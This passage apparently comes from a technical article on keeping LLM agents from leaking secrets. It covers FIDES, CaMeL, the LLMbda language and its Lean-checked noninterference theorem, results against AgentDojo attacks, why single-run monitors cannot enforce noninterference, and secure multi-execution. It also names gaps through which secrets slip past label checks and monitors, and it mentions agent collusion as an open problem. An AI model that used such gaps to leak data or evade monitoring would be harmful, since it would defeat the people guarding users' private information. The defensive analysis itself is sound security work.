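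*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that both systems report strong results on AgentDojo, but it finds gaps in their guarantees. FIDES has a theorem for one agent loop. It deliberately does not track secrets that affect which steps a program takes, and it has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, because they can reveal only a little. The exception is off in FIDES's own evaluation, and it would have to stay off in the booking network because S is a single bit and the exception would release all of it.

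CaMeL is more flexible because its privileged model writes a program for each task, but it has no comparable theorem. One gap is a classic problem with run-time labels. Suppose a program changes a variable only when S = 0. If the variable keeps its old value, this reveals that S = 1, but no instruction touched the variable in that run, so nothing added a label to it. Another gap is that ordinary code outside the label tracking can restart a blocked program, and each block may reveal a little more.

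CaMeL also completed about half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off.

### A language with a noninterference theorem

Garby and colleagues respond with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. A program can send prompts and receive answers. It can also *fork* a conversation, so that the model answers a question in a copy that the program then discards, or *clear* the conversation and start again. Programmers can use these operations to keep secret or untrusted text out of later steps without a fixed division into two models. The model can also answer with program code, which LLMbda runs under the same rules.

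Their main theorem is a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during the run. Roughly, secret inputs do not change the probabilities of the public results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem is about probabilities because language models sample their answers, and this focus on probabilities makes it close to the requirement that seemed right for L.

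Real programs need exceptions. For instance, an agent may have to act on an address from an email, even though emails are untrusted. LLMbda has an explicit command, *endorse*, for declaring such data trustworthy, and reviewers can search for it in the code. A second theorem shows that endorsing data does not weaken the protection of secrets.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorems. The interpreter that runs LLMbda programs and calls the language model is part of the same Lean code, and a further theorem shows that its results have the probabilities that the language's definition specifies. Proofs about the language alone would not rule out bugs in the interpreter.

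Several things remain outside:

- Whether a program finishes can still depend on a secret. If other software restarts it again and again, the leaks can add up, as in CaMeL.
- Someone has to attach the right labels to the inputs. If the calendar delivers S without the mark "secret", the theorem does not protect it.
- The theorem compares results, so it presumably does not cover how long a program takes to produce them.
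- The tools, the operating system and the company that hosts the language model are not part of the proof. If the host mixed up two customers' conversations, S could reach the client by that route.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on the same banking tasks. With the label checks always on, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. These results cover only one of AgentDojo's four areas, but they suggest that strict checks need not halve the number of tasks an agent completes.

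### What a single run cannot show

CaMeL's problem with the unchanged variable is an example of a general limit on run-time monitoring. In 2000, Fred Schneider, who later worked with Clarkson on hyperproperties, showed that a monitor able to watch one run and stop it can enforce only safety properties of single runs, and noninterference is not one of these.

A system with only one possible run satisfies N, the booking requirement, because there is no second run to compare with the first. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after seeing some run t. A system whose only run is t would trigger the same alarm, and that alarm would be false because the system leaks nothing. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore cannot raise any alarm, even when a system violates N.

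Every run of the leaking network also occurs in one of the two harmless networks from earlier, one of which always offers the morning and the other always the afternoon. So even though real networks have more than one run, no run gives the monitor grounds for an alarm. A better model inside the monitor would not help, because no single run contains the information the monitor needs.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents that may use private information only for a stated purpose. It concludes that a monitor must either compare runs or accept false alarms.

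### Three ways to deal with the limit

Engineers can accept false alarms, compare runs, or keep the secret from the part of the system that talks to the client. The table shows what the client would receive from the leaking network in each case.

| P | S | No protection | Labels | Comparing runs | Secret withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | afternoon | nothing | afternoon | afternoon |
| 0 | 1 | afternoon | nothing | afternoon | afternoon |
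| 1 | 0 | morning | nothing | nothing | morning |
| 1 | 1 | afternoon | nothing | nothing | morning |

**False alarms.** Labels enforce a stricter requirement that a monitor can check from one run: nothing marked "secret" goes out. But they also block harmless messages. In the first two rows, the offer is the same for both values of S, but M blocks it because R could see S. The drop in CaMeL's completed tasks gives an idea of how large this effect can be.

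Blocking can itself reveal a secret, because the client may learn S from a missing offer. In the table, labels avoid this by blocking every offer. The Airlock avoids it by making the agent prove a statement that depends only on the request and on what the agent can already see, so a rejected proof reveals nothing about the hidden data.

**Comparing runs.** Before M sends an offer, the monitor could rerun R and L with the other value of S and the same random draws, and block the offer if the two results differ. This applies the earlier paired test to live requests. It raises no alarm in the first two rows and doubles the computation.

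When a secret has more than two possible values, one comparison is not enough. Suppose S can be "nothing", "dentist", "school" or "hospital", and the network offers the afternoon only when S is "hospital". A monitor that always compares the real value with "nothing" will block the offer only on hospital days, so the client can infer "hospital" when no offer arrives. To prevent this, the monitor has to try every possible value. If the secret consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, this takes more than a billion runs.

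The extra runs must not have real effects either. If the agent pays a deposit, the second run needs a simulated payment tool. If the engineers cannot fix the random draws, they have to compare probabilities, which took about 19,200 runs for each value of S in the earlier example. This is far too many for a live request, so comparing runs is more useful for testing a system than for guarding it.

**Withholding the secret.** Secure multi-execution runs one copy of the program for each security level. The public copy receives a fixed default in place of the secret, and only this copy may send output to the public. The secret copy receives the real value, but the system discards anything it tries to send to the public. The output the client sees therefore cannot depend on S, because the copy that produced it never received S. With the default S = 0, the leaking R sends the same output as the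 safe R would. The guarantee also holds when the program makes random draws, provided that the draws do not depend on the secret.

A network that already satisfied noninterference behaves as before, because its offers were the same for every value of S. In the last row, the client now gets the morning, although R's summary would have kept it free. If the calendar's owner wants to keep it free, the offer has to depend on S, and the owner must agree to that exception to noninterference.

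The amount of computation depends on the number of audiences. If the assistant writes to ten colleagues and a client, and each of them may see different parts of the calendar, eleven copies of the assistant are needed. Each real action must happen only once, in the copy whose level it belongs to. The public copy must not wait for the secret one, since the delay could reveal S.

The booking network has a single audience and writes nothing secret, so it needs only the public copy. The engineers can keep S away from L, as the safe network does. This seems the best of the three options for language models whenever the task allows it. It needs no alarm or second run, and it works the same way with a new model. It fails when the assistant must use the secret to do its job and then discuss the result with an outsider.

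### More than one agent

Most of these systems protect one agent at a time. ContrAgent treats the other agents as part of the environment, and Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across agents to future work. Ciliberto and colleagues develop their theory for one agent under one contract. The budgets cover several agents but limit only their spending.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues list the verification of multi-agent systems among ten open problems. They conclude that checking agents one by one cannot capture patterns that arise from their interaction, such as collusion, failures that spread between agents, and trust that one agent passes on to another. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the survey's nine main claims.
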